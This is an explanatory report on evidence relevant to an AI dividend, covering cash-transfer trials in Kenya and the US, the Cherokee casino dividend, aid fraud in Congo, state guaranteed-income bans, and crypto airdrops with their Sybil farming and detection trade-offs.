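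### Kenya: twelve years, two years or all at once

In 2018 GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends money to poor people's phones, began paying every adult in 195 Kenyan villages. Before the payments, 85% of households in the area had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, assigned 295 villages at random to four groups:

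| Group | Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two parts two months apart |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

The daily amount was enough for basic food and perhaps a little health care and schooling. Each adult was entitled to separate payments, so a woman who left her husband kept hers.

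The researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when people in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. Any differences in the groups' behavior therefore came from how people had received the money or how much more they expected.

In the 12-year villages, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their sales minus costs nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in small shops. The lump-sum villages did at least as well, while the two-year villages gained noticeably fewer businesses. People did not work less overall in any of the three groups, but those in the 12-year villages spent fewer hours on other people's farms and more working for themselves.

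Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of a household that can't borrow:

next period's wealth = R × (wealth − spending + income)

R is what a household gets back for each dollar it saves or invests. For ordinary savings, R is below 1 because villagers have no way to keep money both safe and protected from inflation. Some households could get an R well above 1 by opening a business, but they would first have to pay a one-off cost, such as stocking a shop.

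The researchers ran the model with a one-off cost of $2,900, almost as much as the $3,000 household lump sum (both figures adjusted for Kenya's lower prices). Lump-sum households with a business opportunity paid the cost immediately, while twelve-year households saved up and paid it later. Two-year households never paid it, because by the time they had saved enough, their payments would be about to stop, leaving little to put into the business. When the researchers halved the cost, all three groups invested immediately.

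In practice, villagers used rotating savings clubs to turn small payments into large ones. Everyone in a club pays in each month and the members take turns collecting the whole pot, so if ten people each pay $10, one of them gets $100. People in the 12-year villages put far more into these clubs than people in the other groups, with extra contributions worth about a fifth of their yearly payments. This fits the model well, although the data on the clubs come only from a later phone survey.

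The lump sum cost less than a sixth as much as twelve years of payments, which come to about $3,290 per adult. But the 12-year recipients still had a decade of payments to come, so the comparison covers only the start of what they will get. Depression fell about twice as much in the 12-year villages as in the lump-sum ones, perhaps because lump-sum households had put their money at risk and had nothing more coming. Children's growth improved measurably only in the two-year villages. Two of the five authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the team registered its main outcomes in advance. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who had no part in the trial, called it a "well-executed study" in OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023).

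For an AI dividend, the most useful comparison is between the two-year and 12-year groups. Both had received the same amount, but the 12-year group, trusting that more was coming, invested more of it. A dividend that a legislature might cut would lose some of this benefit even in years when it was paid in full. Paying several years' money in advance would help people who want to start a business or retrain, but it would also let others spend their future income early, as many Russians in effect did when they sold their vouchers.

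### Neighbours and prices

Giving $1,000 to every family in a town, rather than just one, might lead shops to raise their prices, which could cancel part of the gain. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in rural Kenya with one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The money equalled over 15% of the local economy's yearly output. The researchers randomised payments across 653 villages and varied the share of villages paid in each area, which let them compare markets near many recipients with markets near few.

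Consumer prices rose by about 0.1%. Households that received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought things from them or from businesses that employed them. The researchers measured the total effect as a multiplier:

multiplier = increase in local output / money transferred = 2.5

$1,000 in payments led to about $2,500 of extra local production. Prices barely moved, probably because many rural businesses had time to spare. A shopkeeper who serves ten customers a day can serve fifteen without hiring anyone.

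Infant mortality fell by 48% in rural Kenyan households that received GiveDirectly's money, according to a working paper from late 2025 reported by Time (2026).

The charity is now repeating the approach on a larger scale in Malawi. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a $198 million programme that is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. In one village, residents have opened a food stall, a rest house and a cinema that charges 12 cents a ticket.

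A rich country shouldn't expect a multiplier of 2.5. Foreign donors paid for the Kenyan transfers, so the money came from outside the economy, as it does with Alaska's dividend. A payment funded by national taxes would not bring in outside money. If the government created the money through its central bank instead, it would risk the kind of inflation that eroded the value of Iran's payments.

The supply of some things, most obviously land, can't grow to meet demand. In the basic income trial, people's estimates of their land's value rose by more than all the cash they had received, and new buildings explain only part of the rise. Few plots change hands in these villages, so the estimates may be wrong, but they suggest that a mass payment could raise housing prices even if food prices stayed flat. In a city with few empty flats, landlords could take a good part of an extra $1,000 a month through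 higher rents. No American trial has paid enough people in one place to test this.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed American evidence comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, founded and helped to fund. For its study, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago and in nearby rural counties from November 2020 to October 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

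Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, combined surveys with phone diaries and the earnings that employers report to the states. Their September 2025 revision gives these effects, compared with the $50 group:

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Share of participants with a job | Down 3.9 percentage points |
| Participant's working time | Down 1.4 hours a week |
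| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | Down about $1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | Down about $3,300 |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Share starting a business | No clear change |

The two payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. Households had about 29 cents less other income for each extra dollar, which left them roughly $8,100 a year better off. Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did.

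Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, with smaller increases in spending on durable goods and education. Their net saving was very small. They used their extra free time mainly for leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, though they had thought a secure income might let people hold out for better jobs and had asked detailed questions about pay, conditions and treatment by managers. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small improvements. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one. Perhaps a shop in Kenya needs only a few hundred dollars that its owner can't borrow, while one in the United States needs much more than a monthly payment.

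The effects on health were also disappointing. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both then returned to the comparison group's level. In the trial's separate health study, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients used more hospital care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed better physical health.

The charities also had to make sure that people didn't lose welfare benefits because of the payments. They excluded anyone whose household received federal disability payments or lived in subsidised housing. Illinois passed a law that let participants keep food aid, child care help and several other benefits, while Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. A national dividend would reach the people this trial excluded, and without similar laws, some of the poorest could lose so much in benefits that they gained almost nothing.

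### The dispute over the fall in work

Many reporters took the results to mean that a guaranteed income makes people less productive. *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (Gerena, 2024) disputes that reading but accepts that working hours fell slightly. Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that has given cash to more than 200,000 households. Elizabeth Rhodes, the trial's research director, told The 19th (2024) that asking whether cash is good is like asking whether food is good.

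When Gerena wrote, the researchers estimated that employment fell by 2.0 percentage points. They later revised this to 3.9 points, a figure that combines surveys, which alone give a fall of 2.2 points, with employers' reports, which alone give 6.6. The employers' reports leave out gig and contract work, so recipients who switched to it would wrongly appear to have stopped working, but the surveys show no sign of a switch. The fall in work is therefore better established than it was in 2024, but it is still moderate, at about 5% of normal hours.

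Whether working less is bad depends partly on what the payments are for. The recipients chose the free time and presumably valued it. The government loses some tax, but the loss is manageable. If it collects 20 cents of each dollar people earn, a 29-cent fall in earnings for each dollar paid out costs it about 6 cents. The evidence is weaker for supporters' argument that people use the time to study or care for their families. Vivalt and colleagues found no extra time spent on childcare and no overall rise in degrees, although younger recipients may have studied more.

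Other American trials have found smaller effects on work. New mothers who got $333 a month for six years in the Baby's First Years programme were no less likely to have a job. The same was true of residents of Chelsea, Massachusetts, who got $400 a month for nine months. In Compton, California, households that got an average of $450 a month for two years had moderately lower incomes from other sources. The OpenResearch trial may have found a larger effect because its payments were larger, but the trials also enrolled different kinds of people in different years.

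A permanent payment could reduce work by more than any of these. Hardly anyone would leave a career for $12,000 a year, knowing that the money will stop after three years. But much of the concern about people working less assumes that employers need the workers. If AI had made jobs scarce, a person who quit might make room for someone who wanted the job more. Employers were short of staff for much of the OpenResearch trial, so it can't show how people would respond if jobs were scarce.

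The findings don't suggest that Altman's role biased the study in favor of payments, though some readers have reason to suspect it, since AI companies would benefit if the public believed that payments could make up for lost jobs. The team registered its analyses in advance and published results that disappointed many supporters of guaranteed income.

### The Cherokee casino dividend

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in the mountains of North Carolina, has shared its gambling profits with all its members since 1996. Half of the profits pay for tribal services and the rest is divided equally among members. According to an article quoted on the economist Blattman's website, the payment was $500 a year at first and $6,000 by 2001, when it made up a quarter to a third of the average family's income.

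By coincidence, Jane Costello of Duke University had been studying children's mental health in the area since 1993, so her team could compare the same children before and after the payments began. *The Great Smoky Mountains Casino-Dividend Natural Experiment*, an overview of this research, reports that the money lifted 14% of the families out of poverty. Before the casino opened, children in those families scored an average of 4.28 for psychiatric symptoms, against 2.75 for children who had never been poor. Afterwards their scores fell to about the level of the never-poor children. Behavioural symptoms such as aggression and defiance improved, but anxiety and depression hardly changed.

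Randall Akee, Costello and colleagues then followed the children into adulthood. The study had enrolled children aged 9, 11 and 13, so the youngest spent the most years of childhood with the extra income. Akee and colleagues compared younger with older Cherokee children, using non-Cherokee neighbours to account for other changes over time. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and cut by 22% the chance that a 16- or 17-year-old had committed a minor crime. Parents worked as much as before. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* describes later research in which Akee and colleagues found that the payments also improved children's mental health and personality traits.

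These results are much better than OpenResearch's, perhaps because the two studies followed different people for different lengths of time. Children who grow up with less strain at home have many years to benefit, compared with three for the adults in Texas and Illinois. But the Cherokee families were not chosen by lottery. The casino also brought jobs, and the tribe used its half of the profits to build a school and a hospital. The study was small too, with about 350 Cherokee children. Baby's First Years, which did use a lottery and made payments of similar size, had found no clear improvement in children's development by age four. The case that cash transforms children's prospects is therefore weaker than the Cherokee results alone suggest.

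The tribe invests children's dividends in trust. Originally, those who finished high school could collect the money at 18, while the rest had to wait until 21. This gave teenagers a strong reason to graduate, and may account for some of the extra education that Akee and colleagues found. At $6,000 a year and a 5% return, a child's account would reach about $169,000 after 18 years. Many parents worried about giving that much to an 18-year-old, and the tribe later began to pay it in stages that end at 25. Alaska instead gives a child's dividend to the parents straight away, which helps while they are raising the child but may leave nothing for when the child grows up.

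### Who counts as a member

An equal dividend gives each recipient a reason to want fewer recipients. If a tribe of 1,000 people shares $100 million a year, each member gets $100,000. If the tribe removes 100 members, the remaining 900 get $111,111 each, and they are the ones who vote on the rules.

The Pechanga Band in southern California, which owns one of the state's largest casinos, removed more than 200 adults in two rounds in 2004 and 2006 after disputes over their ancestry. Each lost payments worth more than $100,000 a year. Many blamed greed, while tribal leaders said they were only enforcing long-standing rules on descent. The courts didn't settle who was right. The US Supreme Court had left membership almost entirely to the tribes in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), and a federal appeals court later ruled that it had no power to hear a challenge from former Pechanga members.

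Such disputes also have causes other than money. Some tribes have expelled people while paying little or no dividend, and most tribes with casinos haven't expelled anyone. Membership also carries political rights and a place in a community, which people would fight over anyway. Still, dividends give recipients an incentive to exclude others, even in a larger scheme. Removing one Alaskan would add a fraction of a cent to everyone else's dividend, but excluding a tenth of recipients raises the remaining payments by 11%, however many recipients there are. Recent immigrants, prisoners and citizens abroad would be the easiest groups for a national scheme to exclude. They would need a right of appeal to someone who gains nothing from refusing them, which the former Pechanga members did not have.

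### The theft from GiveDirectly in Congo

Trials and charity programmes also have to get the money to the right people, and in 2022 GiveDirectly failed to do this in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. It had set aside about $7 million to give each of some 5,000 families in South Kivu province $392, then $40 a month for two years.

GiveDirectly sends payments to a phone's SIM card, which is registered to the recipient and protected by a PIN. Recipients normally register the card with an independent agent. In South Kivu, the charity let its own staff register the cards so that recipients wouldn't have to travel through areas it considered dangerous. According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), some staff registered a card in the recipient's name, put a different card in the recipient's phone, and kept the registered card to collect the payments themselves.

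The charity had a separate audit team and a call centre that should have noticed the theft. The thieves recruited people in both, who suppressed complaints from families that had received nothing. In January 2023, about five months after the first stolen payments, newly hired auditors found signs of a similar scheme in another province. By then the thieves had taken just under $1.2 million from about 1,900 families, and GiveDirectly has recovered $11,500 of it.

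The charity points out that this was 0.8% of the $144 million it delivered worldwide that year, and cites an estimate that aid organisations typically lose 2% to 5% of their income to fraud. The loss was about a sixth of the South Kivu budget. The electronic records let investigators trace the money, which would have been much harder with banknotes. Fingerprint checks like those India uses for welfare payments might have made the swap harder, but they wouldn't have helped much if the same staff had enrolled the fingerprints.

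Some families lost more than the payments. In The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*, a mother of six said she had quit her job carrying crates of drinks and borrowed money to sell her own drinks. When no payment came, the lender took her phone and the title to the family's land, and her husband left her.

Stopping the payments to prevent further theft also did harm. Families who had been receiving their money had formed savings clubs like those in Kenya. When GiveDirectly suspended the programme, some members had already taken the pot and others were still waiting for their turn, with no money coming in to pay them. The charity restarted payments in February 2024 and began to repay the families whose money had been stolen, but said it couldn't compensate anyone for debts or other losses. Larger schemes will have thefts too. If people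 depend on the money to live, the scheme needs a way to keep paying honest recipients while it investigates.

### State bans and the limits of pilots

Local governments and charities in the United States have run many smaller programmes under the name of guaranteed income. Most are limited to people on low incomes. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review the pilots using a list from the Stanford Basic Income Lab, which includes "any program that disburses regular, unconditional cash payments". The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, puts the total over the past decade at more than 250, in 40 states and the District of Columbia (*Right on Time*, 2026).

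Few of these programmes had permanent funding. In central Iowa, for example, Des Moines put in $500,000, Polk County $250,000 and two suburbs another $115,000, according to Axios' *Iowa Legislature bans funding for "guaranteed income" programs* (2024). The local governments drew on federal pandemic relief, and seven other organisations paid the rest. State legislators banned such programmes while researchers were still comparing the recipients with other families.

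Iowa was one of several states to ban guaranteed income programmes. Hammon (2024), in *States Are Banning Guaranteed Income Programs*, lists a ban in Arkansas in 2023 and bans in Idaho and South Dakota the same year as Iowa's. Legislators in Arizona and Wisconsin also passed bans, but Democratic governors vetoed them, according to Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024). Some of the states that passed bans had no programmes to stop. A vice president of the Economic Security Project blamed the bans on a lobbying campaign by a conservative think tank.

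The wording of these laws affects whether payments can start locally. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2101* (2025) would stop cities and counties from spending tax revenue on a guaranteed income unless state legislators expressly approve it, and would cancel any programmes they had already adopted. It would still allow programmes funded by donors. State laws like this couldn't block a federal dividend, though legislators who voted for them would probably oppose one.

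With the pandemic money running out, supporters now want states to fund guaranteed income from their existing budgets for welfare, child protection and job training, as Fox News' *How guaranteed income advocates strive to turn cash assistance into policy* (2026) reports. The payments would then compete with other programmes for funding every year, as Alaska's dividend has since 2016.

A donor-funded trial avoids that contest. Donors commit the money at the start and the researchers fix the end date, so no legislature has to choose between the payments and a school, and no taxpayer has to give anything up. Recipients can rely on the money for as long as the trial lasts, which makes it good evidence about them. But the same conditions remove almost every reason politicians might have to cut the payments. Even the 12-year payments in Kenya depend only on GiveDirectly and its donors keeping their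 word until about 2030.

The Cherokee dividend has lasted for three decades, even though an elected tribal council could change it. But the tribe pays it from its own business instead of taxing its members, and the few thousand voters who elect the council all receive the money. A national scheme would have many more people who paid in and felt they got too little back.

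## Crypto airdrops: free tokens for anyone with an account

Unlike the charities that ran the Kenyan and American trials, crypto projects that give away tokens usually don't know whom they are paying. An airdrop sends tokens to accounts, and anyone can open as many accounts as they like without giving a name. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) reports that projects gave away tokens worth $4.56 billion this way in 2023.

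### How an airdrop works

Uniswap, a service for swapping one token for another, carried out the airdrop that became the model for later ones. In September 2020 its developers created one billion tokens called UNI, which took only a short computer program. They decided to give 400 UNI to every account that had used the service by 1 September, and listed those accounts from the blockchain's records, a step known as a snapshot. Two weeks after that date they announced the airdrop, and the owner of any listed account could claim its tokens using the account's private key, which works like a password.

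Uniswap Labs' *Introducing UNI* (2020) counts 251,534 qualifying accounts, including about 12,000 that had tried to use the service but never succeeded. Each could claim 400 UNI, worth about $1,200. The Defiant's *Uniswap's UNI Instantly Becomes One of DeFi's Most Widely Held Tokens* compared the grant to a stimulus cheque or a universal basic income.

The grant was the same whether someone had traded $10 or $10 million. But Uniswap also divided 49 million UNI among accounts that had lent it tokens, in proportion to how much they had lent and for how long. As a result, 93.8% of accounts got less than 412 UNI, according to Dune, a blockchain data site, while the largest recipient got 2.1 million.

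Many later projects rewarded activity instead. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply, gave accounts points for using it in various ways before its 2023 airdrop. An account needed at least three points to qualify. Nansen, the data company that helped design the rule, counted 625,143 qualifying accounts, about 28% of those that had ever moved money onto the network. Each received between 625 and 10,250 tokens.

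Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, used a formula in 2022:

reward = 330.49 tokens × early-use multiplier × volume multiplier

The early-use multiplier was higher for accounts that had joined earlier. The volume multiplier was 1 for an account that had moved at least $1,000, 2 for at least $2,000 and 3 for at least $3,000. At the launch price of 13 cents a token, an account that joined at the end of the period got about $44 for moving $1,000 and $131 for moving $3,000.

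Uniswap took its snapshot before announcing the airdrop, so people who heard the news couldn't open more accounts to collect more tokens. This worked much less well once people learned to expect airdrops and began using new services in the hope of a future payment, a practice called farming. People would also expect a yearly dividend after the first payment, so they would have the same chance to prepare.

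### What recipients did with their tokens

In a study last revised in September 2025, Messias and his co-authors followed the tokens from nine airdrops. They counted tokens as sold if the recipient's first transfer was to an exchange, a marketplace for tokens.

| Airdrop | Recipient accounts | Tokens sold in first transfer | Largest recipient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 65.75% | 18.79% |
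| 1inch | 43,806 | 58.67% | 11.66% |
| Optimism | 160,603 | 48.21% | 0.02% |
| ENS | 102,824 | 46.74% | Under 0.01% |
| Uniswap | 221,087 | 43.69% | 1.54% |
| Tornado Cash | 5,474 | 33.71% | 28.77% |
| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 28.64% | Under 0.01% |
| Arkham | 64,724 | 19.79% | 0.85% |
| dYdX | 72,870 | 13.56% | 0.89% |

The study's headline figure, Lido's 65.75%, is its weakest because it is based on only 516 claims. One account received almost 19% of Lido's tokens, so its owner alone could have changed the result by almost 19 percentage points. Lido and 1inch were the only airdrops where recipients sold more than half their tokens straight away. Arbitrum had nearly half of the study's recipients, and they sold 28.64% of their tokens.

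Those who did send their tokens to an exchange typically took five days to do so at Arbitrum and less than three days everywhere else. Some people store tokens on exchanges, so sending them there doesn't always mean selling them, but most of these people probably sold.

Messias and colleagues largely blame farmers for the quick sales. But their data can't distinguish a farmer from an ordinary user who needed rent money, because both would send the tokens to an exchange on the first day.

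The study also measures whether Arbitrum's airdrop won it lasting users. The number of active accounts stayed about 50% above its earlier level, but rival networks with no airdrop at the time grew as much. Transactions per account fell by more than a quarter. Fee income jumped on the day of the airdrop but soon dropped back. Only the value of assets held on the network showed a lasting gain, of more than 50%.

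One rival in the comparison, ZKsync Era, grew partly because people expected it to hold its own airdrop, which makes the comparison less damning.

### Why free accounts attract farmers

A computer can open a blockchain account in a fraction of a second, without anyone's permission. *ZAPs* (2026) cites a basic result by the computer scientist John Douceur: a system that is open to everyone can make Sybil attacks harder, but it can't prevent them without some outside check on identity. Such a system has only a record of what accounts do, so if one person makes two accounts behave as two people would, the record won't show that the same person controls both.

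A farmer's profit depends on four things:

profit = number of accounts × (chance of payment × payment − cost per account)

Suppose an airdrop pays $200, qualifying costs $20 in fees, and the project catches half of all fake accounts. Each fake account makes $80 on average, so a thousand of them make $80,000. The project could remove the profit by raising the cost of qualifying to $100, but every honest user would then also have to pay $100 to receive $200.

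Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, calculated the real costs for 150 groups of accounts that other users had reported to Hop. A farmer didn't need a separate $1,000 for each account, because the same money could pass through one account after another. Hop disqualified all 150 groups. If it had paid them, 69% would have made a profit, mostly of less than $10,000, and the rest would have spent more on fees than they received. Farmers careful enough to avoid being reported aren't in the data, and they may have done better.

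The largest farming operation in the study by Messias and colleagues took place on ZKsync Era in July 2023, almost a year before the network's airdrop. Over nine days, one farmer handed out a worthless token called Gemstone to more than 20,000 accounts that the farmer controlled. The accounts sent nearly all of it to an exchange that the farmer had also built. This gave each account a record of trading, which the farmer expected ZKsync to reward.

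Before the airdrop, ZKsync's founder promised to reward "real people first", according to The Block's *ZKsync to airdrop 3.6 billion ZK tokens next week* (2024). ForkLog reported that one person still collected about 3 million tokens, worth roughly $700,000, through 85 accounts.

Estimates of how many accounts farmers control vary widely. The figures for Hop come from Liu and Zhu's *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022). X-explore, a blockchain analysis group, produced the figures for Arbitrum and Celestia. ChainCatcher published the Arbitrum figures in *Arbitrum Airdrop Research* (2023), and ForkLog reported the Celestia ones. The other two come from Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* and Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection*.

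| Airdrop | Accounts judged to be farmed | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop | 10,253 of 43,058 | 24% | Removed before payment |
| Arbitrum | 148,595 of 624,136 | 24% | Received 21.8% of the tokens |
| Celestia | Not given as a total | 41% | Received tokens |
| LayerZero | 800,000 of about 6 million | 13% | Named on a preliminary list |
| Linea | 516,960 of 1,297,203 | 40% | Removed before payment |

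The estimated share of tokens depends heavily on which accounts are included. X-explore's figure of 21.8% for Arbitrum covers only large groups and accounts it was very confident about. When it included every group of accounts that often sent each other money, the share rose to 48%. That wider count must include many people who keep two or three accounts, and perhaps some friends and relatives.

The Arbitrum Foundation removed suspicious accounts before paying, so X-explore's estimate covers the ones it missed. In one group, 2,997 accounts each received about $2 from the same exchange over five days in August 2022. Together they later collected 1.83 million tokens, worth about $2.8 million at the price ChainCatcher used to value other farmers' tokens.

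Who bears the loss depends on the payout rule. Messias and colleagues summarise a model by two of them in which a project that promises a fixed amount per account can lose an unlimited sum to farmers. If the project instead divides a fixed total equally, its losses are limited, but every fake account shrinks honest users' shares. At Linea's rate of 40% fake accounts, honest users would have received 60% of what they should have.

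### Asking farmers to confess

In May 2024, LayerZero, whose software passes messages between blockchains, gave farmers two weeks to identify themselves and keep 15% of their tokens (Mitch 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). Farmers who stayed silent would get nothing if the company caught them, and anyone who successfully reported one would receive 10% of that farmer's tokens.

Luo and colleagues include this kind of offer in a model. A farmer who confesses keeps a share *s* for certain, while one who stays silent keeps everything unless caught, which happens with probability *p*. Confessing pays only if:

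s ≥ 1 − p

With *s* at 15%, a farmer should confess only if the chance of getting caught is at least 85%. A farmer who put that chance at 50% would expect to keep half the tokens on average by staying silent, more than three times the 15% LayerZero offered.

Ten days after the offer began, LayerZero's chief executive said that people had confessed to farming with up to 100,000 accounts, according to ForkLog. The company then published its list of 800,000 suspects. The offer clearly helped LayerZero find some farmers with little effort, but it probably frightened some honest users too. LayerZero's examples of farming included using certain popular apps, and ended with the warning "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil." An honest person with several accounts might have given up 85% of their tokens to be safe.

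A government could copy the amnesty but would struggle to defend the 15%, because it would be paying people for false claims. If payments were large, rewards for informers would also give people a reason to accuse their neighbours.

### Detection and its mistakes

Projects look for accounts that behave too much alike. Liu and Zhu describe two common patterns in how farmers supply their accounts with money. In one, a central account pays all the others, and in the other, the same money moves down a chain from account to account. They also compare the order in which accounts do things. For each account, they list every pair of actions in order, and then calculate:

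similarity = pairs the two accounts share / all pairs that either account has

If one account sends tokens, then lends some, then withdraws them, it has three pairs of actions: send–lend, send–withdraw and lend–withdraw. Another account that sends, lends and then swaps has send–lend, send–swap and lend–swap. The accounts share one of the five different pairs, so their similarity is 0.2. Accounts run by the same program often score close to 1.

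Honest users can also look alike, because people who follow the same online tutorial perform the same steps in the same order, and customers of a large exchange all receive their first tokens from the same account. Liu and Zhu add that some later projects copied Hop's list of farmers and refused those accounts too, which they consider inappropriate. An honest user wrongly put on the list could therefore miss several payments.

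Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, tested a newer method on accounts from a giveaway by Binance, the exchange where three of them work. It combines the timing and size of each account's transfers with those of the accounts around it. Applied to their full set of accounts, its accuracy would mean roughly these results:

| | Older method | Newer method |
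|---|---|---|
| Farmed accounts caught, out of 23,240 | 19,000 | 21,300 |
| Honest accounts wrongly flagged, out of 170,461 | 4,900 | 1,300 |

The newer method would wrongly flag about 0.8% of honest accounts. At that rate, 2.6 million of the 340 million US residents would not receive their payment.

The true error rate may also be higher. Binance's staff labelled an account as farmed if they suspected it and its owner either didn't appeal or lost. As in Alaska, some people with good cases probably never appealed, so some accounts counted as correctly caught may have belonged to honest users. The method also might not stay accurate. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) points out that farmers change their tactics once a detection system is in use, and that routing money through exchanges hides the links between accounts.

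Linea, another Ethereum network, shows how much the threshold matters. Analysts at Nansen first flagged 654,443 accounts, just over half the total. They decided this would punish ordinary people with several accounts, so they loosened the rules to target mainly groups of around 20 or more accounts. That cleared 137,483 accounts, some of which surely belonged to small farmers. Polk, one of the analysts, says they chose to let some farmers through rather than exclude real users. Linea also let people dispute its decisions.

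That is a sensible choice for a company giving away tokens. A public scheme would have more trouble with it, because anyone with fewer than 20 accounts could collect on all of them, which would reward small-scale cheating.

### What insiders keep

Uniswap's developers reserved 40% of all UNI for team members, future employees, investors and advisers, to be released over four years. This was about four times as much as they divided equally among users. Founders and investors normally own a large part of a business, and Uniswap published the allocation from the start. But someone who heard only that Uniswap gave tokens to a quarter of a million accounts would badly overestimate how widely it shared the wealth.

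UNI holders also vote on how Uniswap spends its shared treasury, with one vote per token. Making a proposal requires the backing of 1% of all tokens, equal to 25,000 of the flat grants, and passing it requires 4% in favour, or 100,000 grants. Small holders can assign their votes to a representative, and Uniswap Labs said its team wouldn't take part directly for the foreseeable future. But a handful of large investors can reach these thresholds far more easily than tens of thousands of small holders who don't know each other.

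The largest recipients are sometimes hard to identify. The owner of the account that took 11.66% of 1inch's tokens is unknown, but the account has taken part in at least 12 other airdrops, and Messias and colleagues suspect it is part of a farming operation. At Tornado Cash, the account with the largest share belonged to the project's own governing body.

Insiders who learn the snapshot date and the minimum activity early can also profit by preparing multiple accounts that just qualify. Critics accused an employee of one project, AltLayer, of making $200,000 this way, although others later dismissed the case as a coincidence. Such accusations are hard to settle because an insider's accounts can look the same as a lucky user's. An audit after the payment can find suspicious patterns, but by then the insider may have sold the tokens.

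### What the tokens are worth afterwards

When many people receive the same token on the same day, sellers can easily outnumber buyers. Within about a day of ZKsync's airdrop, 41.1% of the 10,000 largest recipients had sold everything and another 30.1% had sold some, according to The Block's *41% of top ZKsync token airdrop recipients sold full allocation* (2024). These 10,000 recipients made up only 1.4% of eligible accounts, but ForkLog put their sales at about $110 million.

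Friend.Tech, a social media app, had one of the worst outcomes. Messias and colleagues cite a news report that its token fell 98% after its 2024 airdrop, which would have reduced a $1,000 grant to $20. By comparison, Alaska's dividend fell 60% in 2023.

Some tokens keep their value. UNI launched at $3, and its total market value of $3.9 billion in April 2025 works out to at least about $3.80 a token, so people who sold their 400 UNI on the first day missed a modest gain. But recipients had no way of knowing whether their tokens would keep their value or lose nearly all of it, and a household can't plan around a payment that uncertain.

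### Tokens as a way to share AI wealth

The quick sales matter less for sharing AI's gains than the studies suggest. A crypto project wants loyal users, so it wastes tokens on people who sell them and leave. If the aim is to give people money, a laid-off call-centre worker who sells a token for $1,200 and pays the rent has used it as intended.

The people who sell first get the best price, and experienced traders with automated tools are faster than everyone else. At Arkham, 87% of eligible accounts claimed on the first day. Someone who needed a week to learn how an exchange works could receive far less for the same token, a problem that cash payments don't have. And if a token is meant to provide income for years, people who sell early give up that income, as with Russia's vouchers.

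Fake accounts and concentrated ownership, however, do harm whatever a scheme's aim. Farmers use fake accounts to take money meant for other people, and an allocation that gives insiders four times as much as the public spreads wealth poorly.

Rules that reward activity would also work badly for sharing the gains from AI. An AI company that gave users tokens based on how much they used its chatbot would pay its heaviest customers most and give nothing to a warehouse worker who had never opened an account. It would also encourage people to run programs that chat all day. Flat grants avoid this, but they make it more profitable to open extra accounts, because each one earns the full amount with very little effort.

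Some people would miss out even under a simple rule. About 12% of the accounts that qualified for Uniswap's flat grant, and 7% of those that qualified for Arbitrum's tokens, had not claimed by the time Messias and colleagues collected their data. Some of the owners had probably lost their private keys, which nobody can replace. The unclaimed share would presumably be higher among the general public, since these owners already used crypto.

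Airdrop organizers have to judge people by their transactions because they have little other information about them. A national scheme can use birth, tax and residence records, as Alaska does. A company that wanted to pay people around the world would need some other outside check, such as the iris scans used by the crypto project World. A weak check isn't enough. All the accounts Nansen examined for Linea had already passed a test meant to prove their owners were human.

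## Checking that each claimant is one real person

A payment scheme can err by paying someone who isn't entitled to the money or by refusing someone who is.

Most checks produce something like a score, such as how closely a fingerprint matches the one on file, and the scheme has to set a minimum score it will accept. Raising it stops more false claims but also refuses more honest people. To accept fewer false claims without refusing more honest people, the scheme needs better information, such as a second fingerprint or an up-to-date register of deaths.

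Suppose a scheme offers $1,000 and receives 300 million claims, of which 270 million are honest and 30 million are false. If the check gets 1% of each group wrong, the results are:

honest claims refused = 0.01 × 270 million = 2.7 million

false claims paid = 0.01 × 30 million = 300,000

The error rates are the same, but the scheme wrongly refuses nine people for each false claim it pays. The table adds a looser and a stricter limit, with made-up error rates.

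| Limit | Honest claims refused | False claims paid | Withheld from honest people | Paid on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 0.3%, or 810,000 | 3%, or 900,000 | $810 million | $900 million |
| Middle | 1%, or 2.7 million | 1%, or 300,000 | $2.7 billion | $300 million |
| Stricter | 2%, or 5.4 million | 0.5%, or 150,000 | $5.4 billion | $150 million |

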